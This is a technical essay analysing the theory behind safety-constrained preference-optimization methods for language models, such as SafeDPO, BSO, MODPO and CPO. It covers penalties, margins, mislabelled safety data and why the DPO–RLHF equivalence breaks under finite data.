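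The bound is exact in the worst case, where every unsafe response has the highest reward, every safe one has the lowest, and the safe share is exactly δ. In that case, with β = 0.1, a penalty of 10 leaves 99% of responses unsafe, while a penalty of 11 leaves only 0.45% unsafe. A developer who underestimates the reward range by one or two units could therefore miss the goal completely, and the range is hard to estimate without a reward model.

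Proposition 4.2 of the paper follows from the bound. If the penalized policy gives unsafe responses a total probability of $u$, it gives each safe response $1-u$ times its probability under $\pi^*$. The total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses, is therefore exactly $u$. As $C$ grows, $u$ goes to zero and the penalized policy converges to $\pi^*$. This part of the theory is sound. SafeDPO never uses $C$, so the bound is mainly useful in practice to developers who put a finite penalty in the reward.

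### What the proof does with two unsafe responses

By Proposition 4.3, the DPO loss on the edited pairs equals the DPO loss on ideal preferences that follow $r_c$, for any model weights. For pairs with at least one safe response, this follows from the table. For two unsafe responses, the reward gap is $-\infty - (-\infty)$, which is undefined, so the Bradley-Terry model can't give a preference probability.

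In the appendix, Kim and colleagues argue that unsafe responses get zero weight under $r_c$, so pairs of unsafe responses lie "outside the support" of the ideal preference data and contribute nothing to its loss. But they define the ideal data only by which response wins a given pair, not by where the pairs come from. If both responses came from the optimal policy, no pair would contain an unsafe response, which would also rule out the pairs of one safe and one unsafe response that the proof includes. If the responses came from the reference policy or the original dataset, both kinds of pair would occur, and the ideal loss would include comparisons between two unsafe responses, which have no defined winner.

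The proof's equality therefore doesn't cover the discarded pairs. Defining the ideal loss only over pairs with at least one safe response fixes this, but then the discarded pairs are missing because the definition excludes them, not because of anything in $r_c$.

In the 2025 preprint, Kim, Jang and colleagues instead keep pairs of unsafe responses in their original order and claim the same exact equality. They state in their proof that the gap in $r_c$ between two responses with the same safety label equals the gap in $r$. This fails for two unsafe responses because their gap in $r_c$ is undefined.

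If the penalty $C$ on unsafe responses is finite, it cancels between two unsafe responses, as the flat penalty in *BSO* does. The optimal gap between them therefore depends only on helpfulness, however large $C$ is. The older rule, which keeps these pairs, is consistent with every finite penalty, while the newer rule, which discards them, loses information about the order of unsafe responses. This loss doesn't matter in the limit as $C$ goes to infinity. In a real training run, discarding the pairs is probably safer, because keeping them could make the more helpful unsafe response more likely.

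The scores for models of five sizes are identical in both versions of the paper, so it is unclear which rule produced them. The experiments therefore don't show which rule is better.

### Prompts with no safe response in the data

Discarding a pair does no harm if other pairs compare the same unsafe responses with safe ones. But if every recorded response to a prompt is unsafe, SafeDPO discards all of that prompt's pairs. The loss then has no terms for that prompt, so it is the same whether the policy always answers the prompt unsafely or always refuses.

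The feasibility assumption doesn't prevent this, because it concerns what the reference policy can produce, not what the dataset contains. If the reference policy gives safe responses 1% of the time, two sampled responses will both be unsafe 98% of the time, and ten will all be unsafe 90% of the time. A developer would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of getting at least one safe response. Writing a refusal and adding it as the winner of a new pair would take much less work.

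Since all prompts share the model's weights, training on other prompts may well teach the model to refuse these too, but the equivalence theorem doesn't guarantee this generalization.

Pairs in which both responses are unsafe may be common. GPT-4o-mini's judgments in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* imply that both responses were unsafe in about 82% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, only the preferred one was safe in 16%, and both were safe in about 2%. With these labels, SafeDPO would discard the 82%, and the model could learn which safe responses are more helpful from only the 2%. SafeDPO uses the dataset's own labels, which may be less strict, so it could discard far fewer pairs in practice.

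### An optimum at infinity

After the edits, the safe response wins every comparison with an unsafe one. Under DPO, any unanimous preference like this makes the optimal log-ratio gap infinite at every β, so no real training run reaches it.

A finite gap can be large enough in practice. If the reference policy gives an unsafe response 99% of the time and a safe one 1% of the time, a gap of 11.5 reduces the unsafe share to 0.1%. At that gap, the loss on the pair is 0.28 when β = 0.1, well above its limit of zero, but only about 0.00001 when β = 1. A small β therefore makes the constraint easier to approach.

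At the optimum, β controls only the gaps between safe responses. In tests on Llama 3.1, Cherednichenko and Klypa found that changing β did not predictably limit how far SafeDPO or DPO moved the model from the reference. This fits the theory, but finite training could also cause it.

Kim and colleagues say that the same edits work with other preference losses, including IPO's, and that the resulting methods inherit SafeDPO's guarantees. IPO does not inherit them, because its squared loss sets a finite target of $1/(2\beta)$ for the gap between two responses, even when one always wins. Suppose the edited data always ranks the three example responses in the order safe answer, refusal, unsafe answer. IPO's optimum at β = 1 then gives the unsafe answer 23.0% of the time. The share falls to 0.12% at β = 0.1 but never reaches zero. The edits produce the right winners for IPO too, but a hard constraint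 also needs a loss that keeps falling as the gap grows.

### When the safety labels are wrong

SafeDPO treats every safety label as correct. If a safe response is labelled unsafe, it loses every comparison with responses labelled safe, and its optimal probability is zero. An unsafe response labelled safe is compared with the safe responses on helpfulness and may be preferred to them. In the three-response example, mislabelling the unsafe answer would bring back the helpfulness-only policy, which gives that answer 66.5% of the time.

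Occasional random mistakes do less damage if each pair has many labels. Suppose annotators reverse the two safety labels of a pair 5% of the time. The safe response is then preferred in 95% of the edited comparisons, and the optimal gap is $\ln 19/\beta$ instead of infinity. At β = 0.1 this gap is 29.4, which still cuts the odds of the unsafe response by a factor of about six trillion, but at β = 1 the factor is only 19. With one annotation per pair, no other labels offset a mistake, so a single one can push the gap towards infinity in the wrong direction.

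*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* describes a PKU-SafeRLHF pair in which the response labelled safe helps with an illegal request and the response labelled unsafe does not. SafeDPO would train the model to give the first response and never the second.

Adding annotators would not resolve disagreement about what counts as unsafe. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on judging text against changeable safety policies, compares PKU-SafeRLHF's labels with those from a stricter rubric adapted from one by the industry group MLCommons. Labels changed mainly for borderline responses that presented harm-related facts neutrally but could still help someone cause harm. The paper attributes these changes to systematic differences between the two standards rather than random noise. SafeDPO's optimal policy gives such a response zero probability under the stricter rubric, but under the dataset's own labels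 the probability depends on how helpful the response is.

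## What a margin changes and what it leaves alone

SafeDPO's optional margin adds a constant Δ inside the loss for every mixed pair (one safe and one unsafe response). Kim and colleagues claim that this constant doesn't change the optimal policy. *BSO*'s loss has the same term, called $C$, but there it is the penalty on unsafe responses and helps determine the optimal policy. Each description is correct for a different kind of training data. We can see why by using the scaled gap $z = \beta h(y_1,y_2)$, which DPO fits to the reward gap.

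### An offset that belongs to the responses

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and the loss contains a constant $d$ that depends on the two responses and changes sign when they swap places. The average loss on the pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(z-d) - (1-p)\log\sigma\big(-(z-d)\big).$$

This is the DPO loss with $z-d$ in place of $z$, so the minimum lies where $z-d$ equals the log odds of the preference:

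$$z = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + d.$$

The offset moves the gap by exactly $d$, regardless of the annotators' preferences. If $d$ is a difference between two scores, $k(y_1)-k(y_2)$, the offset changes the reward from $r$ to $r+k$, and the new optimum is the KL-regularized solution for $r+k$.

*BSO* sets the offset to $d = -C(s_1-s_2)$, where $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. If 80% of annotators prefer an unsafe answer to a refusal, the gap is 1.386 without an offset. With $C=3$, the gap becomes −1.614, and the policy shifts towards the refusal.

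An earlier method, MODPO, obtains its offset from a second reward model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, start from a weighted sum of objectives. With helpfulness and cost as the two objectives, the combined reward is $w r - (1-w)c$, and its optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta h = w\,\big[r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big] - (1-w)\big[c(y_1)-c(y_2)\big].$$

Solving for the helpfulness gap and putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

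$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w}\,h(y_w,y_l) + \frac{1-w}{w}\big[c(y_w)-c(y_l)\big]\right).$$

MODPO trains the policy only on helpfulness preferences and includes the cost as an offset in the loss. In the notation used so far, it optimizes $r-\lambda c$ with $\lambda=(1-w)/w$ and a KL coefficient of $\beta/w$. When $w=0.25$ and the cost is 1 for unsafe responses and 0 for safe ones, the offset is 3, and the quantity inside the loss has the same optimum as in the *BSO* example.

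Zhou and colleagues train one MODPO model for each of several weights $w$ and leave the choice to the developer. In their synthetic safety test, the resulting trade-offs were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning, with about a third of the computation. The method still needs a trained cost or safety model, and any error in that model's score gap shifts the target by λ times that error.

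Zhou and colleagues also note that a developer without preference data could use random preferences. Random preferences make $p$ 50% and the log odds zero, so the offset alone determines the gap.

### A margin that goes to the winner

Now suppose the loss subtracts a constant γ from the gap of whichever response won. If $y_1$ wins, the loss is $-\log\sigma(z-\gamma)$. If $y_2$ wins, it is $-\log\sigma(-z-\gamma)$. The constant no longer changes sign with the order of the responses, so it doesn't simply shift $z$. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives

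$$p\,\sigma(\gamma-z) = (1-p)\,\sigma(\gamma+z).$$

This is a quadratic equation in $e^z$, with the solution

$$e^z = \frac{(2p-1)+\sqrt{(2p-1)^2+4p(1-p)e^{-2\gamma}}}{2(1-p)e^{-\gamma}}.$$

For $p=0.8$ and γ = 1, $e^z$ is 8.62, so the gap is 2.154. The margin of 1 widens the gap by only 0.77, from the original 1.386.

| Annotators preferring $y_1$ | Gap with no constant | Gap with an offset of −3 | Gap with a winner margin of 1 |
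|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.405 | −2.595 | 0.732 |
| 80% | 1.386 | −1.614 | 2.154 |
| 99% | 4.595 | 1.595 | 5.586 |
| 100% | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value |

A winner margin has no effect on an evenly split pair and adds almost the full γ to a nearly unanimous one. It never reverses the preferred order, so, unlike an offset, it can't make a safe response beat an unsafe one that most annotators find more helpful.

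The distortion arises because the two terms no longer sum to one. At a gap of 1.386 with γ = 1, they give $y_1$ a 59.5% chance of winning and $y_2$ an 8.4% chance, leaving 32% for outcomes that never appear in the data.

The distorted gaps between three responses can also fail to add up. If $y_1$ beats $y_2$ and $y_2$ beats $y_3$ by 1.386 each, the Bradley-Terry model gives $y_1$ a lead of 2.773 over $y_3$. With a winner margin of 1, the three fitted gaps are 2.154, 2.154 and 3.718, but the first two add up to 4.308. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses the same sum over three responses to test whether a term added to a gap could be a difference between the responses' individual scores.

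*SimPO*, by Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), is a well-known method that uses a winner margin, with the same γ for every pair. It also replaces the log ratio with the policy's average log probability per token, which removes the reference model. Values of γ between 0.5 and 1.5 generally worked well, and larger margins improved response quality only up to a point. A footnote likens γ to home advantage in sports models, but home advantage behaves like an offset, because it belongs to a team before the match starts, whoever wins. The constant in R-DPO, one of the methods the paper compares with SimPO, also behaves like an offset. It depends on the lengths of the two responses and so lowers the reward of the longer one.

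The other method, DPO with an offset (ODPO), is meant to distinguish strong preferences from weak ones. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) derives its loss by adding Gumbel noise to each response's implicit reward. The probability that the winner's noisy reward exceeds the loser's by more than $\Delta_r$ is then $\sigma(z-\Delta_r)$, where $z$ is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. Training maximizes this probability, with $\Delta_r$ usually set to the logarithm of the difference between the two responses' scores.

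Despite its name, this constant is a winner margin, because the logarithm of a score difference doesn't change sign when the responses swap places. It can also be negative. At the start of training, a pair whose scores differ by $D$ has a gradient weight of $D/(1+D)$, compared with one half in DPO. A difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.09, so the method mostly reduces the weight of pairs whose scores hardly differ.

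Amini and colleagues also tried the plain score difference, which is a true offset. In their film-review task, the logarithmic version reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while the plain version needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward. Because the reward function itself chose the winner of every pair, the optimal gap was infinite for both versions, as in the last row of the table. The comparison therefore measures their effect on training, not on the optimum.

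In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) argue that a winner margin is necessary. They prove that for model classes such as neural networks, a nearly minimal DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the model ranks responses correctly. Their counterexample is a pair of responses so similar that no model in the class can separate their scores by more than a tiny amount, so the loss is close to its minimum even if the order is wrong. They also warn that a uniform margin forces false differences between near-synonyms, and propose a margin that grows with the difference in meaning.

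Their result is about the order of responses, which a winner margin preserves. The KL-regularized solution also requires the right gap sizes, and the margin changes those. The table suggests that false differences between near-synonyms come from having too few labels, since a pair with evenly split labels keeps a gap of zero at any margin.

### Why SafeDPO's margin is neutral

SafeDPO first edits the data so that the safe response wins every mixed pair, then minimizes

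$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta h(y_w,y_l) - (s_l-s_w)\Delta\big).$$

The factor $s_l-s_w$ is 1 for mixed pairs and 0 for pairs of safe responses. Proposition 4.4 states that the losses with and without Δ have the same optimal solutions.

In the proof, the margin vanishes for pairs of safe responses, and the edits have already removed pairs of unsafe ones. For a mixed pair, Kim and colleagues argue that the optimal policy already gives the unsafe response zero probability, so a larger margin doesn't change the optimum. If $z$ is the safe response's gap, the slope of the loss is $-\sigma(\Delta-z)$, which is negative for every finite $z$ and Δ. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap grows, and the optimal gap is infinite for any finite margin. *TPO* (2026) gives the same short proof for the ordinary logistic loss.

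The proposition depends on the safe response winning every time. In the earlier example with safety labels reversed 5% of the time, the optimal scaled gap without a margin is ln 19, or 2.944. Adding a margin of Δ = 10 in favor of whichever response is labeled safe raises the optimal gap to 12.89. *TPO* breaks the condition differently, by adding a penalty of ρ per unit of positive gap. For ρ below one half, this gives a finite optimum at $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$. A SafeDPO margin would then raise that optimum by exactly Δ.

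Even when the optimum is infinite, Δ affects how training approaches it. The weight of a mixed pair in the gradient is $\sigma(\Delta-z)$, where $z$ is the gap. At the start, when $z = 0$, the weight is 0.5 for Δ = 0, 0.88 for Δ = 2 and 0.99995 for Δ = 10. When the gap reaches 10, the weight is 0.00005 for Δ = 0, 0.5 for Δ = 10 and still essentially 1 for Δ = 50.

Kim and colleagues tried Δ = 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The share of harmless responses was high at every value, even without a margin (Δ = 0). This is consistent with the proposition, but the test isn't very sensitive because a share already close to 100% has little room to change. At Δ = 50 the model became less helpful. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the weight staying near 1, so that training keeps pushing down unsafe responses at full strength, as in the unweighted version of DPO that could make models degenerate. They recommend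 a Δ between 0 and 10, and use 10 in their main experiments.

### The same margin without relabelling

Kim and colleagues also added the margin to ordinary DPO, without swapping any pairs. They used three versions of the preference data, and a cost model judged the results:

| Preference data | Harmless at Δ = 0 | Harmless at Δ = 2 | Harmless at Δ = 5 | Harmless at Δ = 10 | Helpfulness at Δ = 0 and 10 |
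|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 38.6% | 43.8% | 49.5% | 51.6% | 10.00, 9.18 |
| Helpfulness labels, only pairs with a safe winner | 50.5% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 62.1% | 9.04, 8.82 |
| Harmlessness labels | 76.8% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% | 1.04, 3.43 |

SafeDPO reached 97.2% with a helpfulness score of 4.86. Kim and colleagues conclude that the relabelling, more than the margin, makes the model safe.

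The first row of the table is also an unintended test of *BSO*'s theory. On unedited helpfulness labels, the margin equals *BSO*'s offset with $C=10$. For an 80% preference, it should move the gap from 1.386 to −8.614, or a log-ratio gap of −86 at the experiment's β of 0.1. This should have nearly eliminated unsafe answers, but almost half of the responses were still unsafe.

The likely reason is that each pair in this dataset has only one helpfulness label. When the unsafe response wins, the loss is $-\log\sigma(z+C)$, where $z$ is now the unsafe response's gap. This loss still falls as $z$ rises, so every such pair trains the model towards the unsafe response, and a larger $C$ only weakens the push. Reaching −8.614 also requires labels from annotators who preferred the safe response. If all the labels favour the unsafe one, the optimal gap is infinite in its favour for any finite $C$.

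The other two rows fit this explanation. Keeping only pairs with a safe winner removes the harmful updates, but it also discards the pairs that could have trained the model to reject helpful unsafe answers. With harmlessness labels, the safe response normally wins mixed pairs, so the margin strengthens updates toward the safe response.

### Deriving BSO by matching ratios

*BSO*, short for Bregman Safety Optimization, derives its offset from the penalized reward $r-Cs$. The derivation has four steps.

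First, it writes the ratio between the optimal probabilities of two responses, with the reward gap taken from the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} e^{-C(s_w-s_l)/\beta},$$

where $p$ is the probability that annotators find $y_w$ more helpful than $y_l$.

Second, it puts everything that depends on the data on one side and everything that depends on the model on the other:

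$$R_{\text{data}} = \frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad R_\theta = e^{-\beta h(y_w,y_l) - C(s_w-s_l)}.$$

The policy is optimal when the two ratios are equal for every pair. In the example with an 80% preference and $C=3$, the data ratio is 0.25 and the model ratio at the optimal gap is $e^{1.614-3}=0.25$.

Third, it measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence. For a strictly convex function $f$, called the generator, this is

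$$f(R_{\text{data}}) - f(R_\theta) - f'(R_\theta)\,(R_{\text{data}}-R_\theta),$$

the error made by approximating $f$ at one ratio with its tangent at the other. It is zero only when the ratios are equal.

Fourth, it removes $R_{\text{data}}$, which nobody can observe. Multiplying by $(1-p)/p$ under the recorded preferences is the same as averaging over the opposite preferences, and swapping the two responses turns $R_\theta$ into $1/R_\theta$. Up to a constant, the average mismatch is therefore the average of

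$$f'(R_\theta)R_\theta - f(R_\theta) - f'(1/R_\theta),$$

which needs only the recorded winners.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, had already derived this family of losses without a safety term. The generator $f(R) = \tfrac12[R\log R-(1+R)\log(1+R)]$ gives the loss $\log(1+R)$, which is the DPO loss. With *BSO*'s ratio it becomes

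$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta h(y_w,y_l)+C(s_w-s_l)\big).$$

This is SafeDPO's formula with $C$ in place of Δ, so *BSO* presents SafeDPO as a special case and SafeDPO's margin as a consequence of the penalized reward. The formulas match, but *BSO*'s derivation averages over the original helpfulness preferences, while SafeDPO averages over edited ones.

### The choice of loss and the size of C

In theory, every generator leads to the same optimal policy. In training, the generators weight pairs differently. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so $R_\theta$ is 1 for a pair with matching safety labels and $e^C$ for a mixed pair with a safe winner. The weights at that point are:

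| Generator | Loss | Matching labels | Mixed pair, $C=5$ | Mixed pair, $C=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\log(1+R)$ | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1 |
| KLIEP | $R+\log R$ | 2 | 149 | 10¹³ |
| LSIF | $R^2-2/R$ | 4 | 44,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Scaled Basu's power (SBA), exponent 0.2 | $R^{1.2}/4.8 - R^{-0.2}/0.8$ | 0.5 | 101 | 10¹⁵ |

*BSO* counts the logistic loss's cap of 1 as a weakness because its aim is to emphasize pairs in which a safe response beats an unsafe one. It chooses SBA, which Kim, Bae and colleagues designed to start with the same weight as DPO. But their formulation had no safety term, so the ratio was 1 for every pair at the start.

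SBA's weight on mixed pairs grows as $e^{1.2C}$, so a large $C$ is numerically unstable. 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so adding a weight of 0.5 to one of 10¹⁵ has no effect. The logistic loss avoids this instability, but on unedited data its weight for a mixed pair with an unsafe winner shrinks to about $e^{-C}$, so those pairs contribute almost nothing.

*BSO* avoids very large values of $C$ by making the same edits as SafeDPO, then trains with what it calls a moderate $C$. The best value was 30, which is still large enough to give the weight of 10¹⁵ in the table. The published runs limit the size of each gradient, which probably kept them stable. But the limit doesn't restore the balance within a batch, so early in training a single mixed pair would determine almost the whole direction of the update.

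The ablations fit this explanation. *BSO* tested values of $C$ from 5 to 50 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Small values barely improved harmlessness, 30 gave the best balance, and harmlessness declined at values of 40 and above. That decline must come from the training process, because raising the penalty in $r-Cs$ can only make the optimal policy safer. *BSO* nevertheless interprets these results as support for its penalized reward. Raising SBA's exponent affects the weights in a similar way to raising $C$, and both helpfulness and harmlessness collapsed when the exponent reached 0.6.

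### What the guarantee covers after the swap

*BSO*'s optimality theorem requires a flexible model, data that cover every pair, and the original helpfulness preferences. The edits break the last two conditions.

After the swap, the safe response wins every mixed pair, so the data ratio is zero. The model can match that ratio only with an infinite gap, whatever the value of $C$. The target is therefore SafeDPO's hard-constraint policy, rather than a policy that gives unsafe answers at the rate implied by $C=3$. Dropping pairs of unsafe responses also reduces coverage in the same way as in SafeDPO.

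SBA causes a further problem because its loss has the term $-R^{-0.2}/0.8$, which goes to minus infinity as $R$ approaches zero. In the original data, labels favouring the other response would stop this, but the swap removes them. A model could then lower the total loss without limit by widening the gap in mixed pairs, however badly it fits the pairs of safe responses. The logistic loss on a mixed pair instead approaches zero as the gap grows, so a model can reduce the total loss further only by fitting the safe pairs. SBA's weight on a mixed pair also starts to rise again once the pair is well separated. When the gap exceeds $C$ by 10, the weight is 1.85, compared with 0.00005 for the logistic loss. *BSO*'s analysis of the generators covers ratios near 1 and very large ratios, but not ratios near zero.

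One formula settles the apparent conflict between the two papers. If the safe response wins a share $q$ of the comparisons in a mixed pair, the logistic loss has its minimum at a safe-over-unsafe gap of

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} + C.$$

With the original labels in the example, $q$ is 0.2 and the gap is −1.386 + 3 = 1.614, so $C$ is a real penalty, as *BSO* says. After the swap, $q$ is 1 and the gap is infinite for every $C$, so the margin is neutral, as Kim and colleagues say. *BSO* derives its loss for the original labels but trains on the swapped ones, where the safety labels already determine the winner and $C$ only changes the weights.

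A developer who wants a finite penalty could adjust the labels instead of adding a margin. For a penalty of 3, the safe response in the example should win $\sigma(1.614)$, or 83%, of the comparisons. MoCAN draws its artificial preferences from a combined reward in the same way. The developer would first need to know how often annotators prefer the unsafe answer (80% of the time in this example), which requires either repeated labels or a reward model.

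## How finite data and incomplete training break the equivalence

The equivalence results compare the policy with the lowest supervised loss over unlimited data to the policy with the highest regularized reward. In practice, developers have a finite set of preference pairs, a network whose weights affect every response at once, and a training run that stops before the optimum. All of these can make a supervised model differ from the reinforcement-learning solution, and some also keep reinforcement learning from reaching that solution.

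### Responses that no pair contains

Like IPO's loss, DPO's constrains only the responses in its pairs. Suppose the reference policy gives a refusal and a vague unsafe answer almost 50% of the time each, and a detailed unsafe answer once in a million times. The dataset compares only the first two, 80% of annotators prefer the refusal, and β = 1. Two very different policies then fit the data equally well:

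| Policy | Refusal | Vague unsafe answer | Detailed unsafe answer | DPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 0.00008% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| B | 8% | 2% | 90% | 0.50 | 12.1 |

Both policies minimize the DPO loss. The reinforcement-learning objective separates them because it computes the KL divergence on the policy's own responses.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves this more generally for both DPO and IPO. If the reference policy cannot produce some response, another policy can fit the rewards of the other responses almost perfectly and still have an infinite KL divergence from it.

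They also show that if the average squared error in DPO's implicit reward is ε, the trained policy loses at most on the order of $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$ in the objective $J$, where $C$ is the largest ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for any policy. In the example, a policy that always gives the detailed answer has a ratio of a million. For reinforcement learning, $C$ is the largest ratio only among policies within a KL divergence of $2R/\beta$ from the reference, where $R$ is the largest score, positive or negative, that the reward model can output.

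This advantage depends heavily on β. With $R = 5$ and β = 1, the optimal policy can multiply the probability of a response by at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the detailed answer stays below 2.2%. With β = 0.1, the maximum factor is $e^{100}$, which rules out almost nothing. The advantage also requires a bounded score, because a reward model that could give the detailed answer an unlimited score would cause the same failure.

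The result shows that bad minimizers exist but doesn't show that training finds them. In a model with a separate adjustable logit for each response, DPO would never change the detailed answer's logit, and training from the reference would end at policy A. A neural network lacks this protection because it uses the same weights for every response.

A small linear model from Song and colleagues' paper shows how sharing parameters across responses can make a preferred response less likely. Three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Suppose the data compare only the second and third, and 80% of annotators prefer the second. At β = 1, fitting the data makes the second response four times as likely as the third. Because the second response's features lie halfway between those of the other two, the first also becomes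 four times as likely as the second. The probabilities are now 76.2%, 19.0% and 4.8%. The first response has gained the most, although it appeared in no comparison, and the preferred second response has fallen from 33.3% to 19.0%.

Song and colleagues point out that this extrapolation can lead a model to a better response than any in its data. But it can also lead to a harmful one. If the third response is a refusal and the second is a partial answer that annotators found more helpful, the first might be the complete set of harmful instructions.

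The proposed remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty computed on fresh responses from the current policy, which need no labels. Under policy B, 90% of these responses would be the detailed answer, so the penalty would push its probability back down. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. PPO still had a higher win rate. The penalty also moves the optimum slightly, because the DPO loss already accounts for the KL term through β. Because the penalty doesn't depend on whether a response is harmful, it can't make an unsafe response less likely if the reference policy already gives it often.

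### Responses that no chain of comparisons links

Even when every response appears in some pair, the loss can have many minimizers. If a prompt has four responses and the data compare only $y_1$ with $y_2$ and $y_3$ with $y_4$, the loss fixes the gap within each pair but not how probability divides between the pairs. This is an old property of the Bradley-Terry model, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that the data identify the scores only if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. Yang and colleagues, whose DPO argument comes next, need the same condition to extend agreement on pairs to agreement on whole policies.

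PKU-SafeRLHF has too few comparisons to meet this condition for every prompt. It contains 265,000 answers to 44,600 prompts, so linking all the answers to each prompt would take at least 220,400 comparisons, but it has only 166,800.

SafeDPO removes more links by discarding pairs of unsafe responses. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are safe and $y_3$ and $y_4$ are unsafe, it keeps the pair $(y_1, y_2)$ and drops $(y_3, y_4)$. The loss then puts no limit on the probability of either unsafe response. A developer can add the missing pairs, such as $y_1$ over $y_3$, without new annotation, because the dataset already has safety labels and SafeDPO ranks every safe response above every unsafe one.

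Adding a penalty on large scores also makes the solution unique, but not necessarily correct. In the four-response example, such a penalty gives both pairs the same average score, regardless of what annotators would have preferred. Reinforcement learning has a unique optimum for a given reward model, but that model's training data also lacks comparisons between the two pairs. Their relative scores therefore depend on how the model generalizes from other prompts, and any errors in those scores carry over to the policy.

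### A condition on the reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO matches reinforcement learning only under a hidden assumption. For every pair in the dataset, the optimal policy must give the winner a higher probability than the loser:

$$\pi^*(y_w \mid x) > \pi^*(y_l \mid x).$$

Because the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by the exponential of the reward gap over β, this is the same as

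$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) < \frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

The condition fails when the reference policy favours the losing response strongly enough, as in the earlier example, where a four-to-one preference at β = 1 raised the better response's probability only from 0.1 to 0.31.

According to Yang and colleagues' main theorem, the two methods are equivalent if and only if the condition holds for every pair. The example contradicts the "only if" part. When 80% of the labels favour the better response, the DPO loss is lowest at a log-ratio gap of 1.386 for any reference policy, and that gap gives the same 0.31. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the optimal policy favours.

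The two halves of the proof make different assumptions about the labels. The "if" half assumes that winners vary at random as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the optimal policy minimizes the DPO loss. The "only if" half assumes that the same response wins every time, and shows that a slightly larger gap would lower the loss. That also holds when the reference policy satisfies the condition, so unanimous labels make the two methods differ in both cases. This problem led Azar and colleagues to IPO.

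The DPO loss can fall while the policy still generates the rejected response more often than the preferred one, so a falling loss doesn't show that the model has become safe. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal policy under the reinforcement-learning objective can also favor the rejected response.

Incomplete training makes this worse. Suppose the reference policy's log probability for the winner is 46.7 below that for the loser, and β = 0.1. By the time the trained policy makes the two responses equally likely, the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.009. A training run of ordinary length may end before the policy reaches that point.

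Such gaps are common. In Yang and colleagues' measurements on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation of the reference gap was 46.7, and 45.5% of pairs violated the condition at β = 0.1. They interpret this as misalignment of the reference policy, but length probably explains much of it. If each token has a probability of 0.6, a response 90 tokens longer has a log probability 46 lower, regardless of its quality. The condition is therefore an odd test of alignment, because it can require the exact text of a long, careful answer to be more likely than that of a one-line reply.

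Their proposed objective, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a reward for favouring the recorded winners:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right].$$

Despite the name, this is a bonus, not a constraint. It leads to the DPO loss with a margin of $\gamma\,[1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) + 1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)]$ once the reference policy's probabilities replace the unknown optimal ones.

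Yang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy favours every winner when γ is large enough. However, the proof treats the margin as an offset and adds all of it to the gap. CPO uses a winner margin, which adds less than its full value when labels are mixed and doesn't change the optimum when they are unanimous. The margin formula also needs rescaling to work on whole responses, because the published setting of γ = 0.25 gives a margin above 250,000 for a response with a probability of one in a million.

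The experiments suggest that a margin helps when the reference policy is poor. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a reference model on rejected responses from 20% of their data, then trained on the rest. CPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.2% for DPO. A margin keeps the gradient weight high for longer, which could explain this result without the equivalence theorem. They have not yet tested their stricter variant, which imposes a minimum gap on every pair as a true constraint.

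### When the preferred response loses probability

In the linear example, the winning response lost probability during training, which researchers call likelihood displacement. DPO's gradient is a weight times $\nabla\log\pi(y_w) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l)$, so the loss falls whenever the loser's probability declines proportionally more than the winner's. If the winner drops from 10% to 1% and the loser from 10% to 0.01%, the log-probability gap grows by 4.6 and the loss falls, while the total probability of all other responses rises from 80% to 99%.

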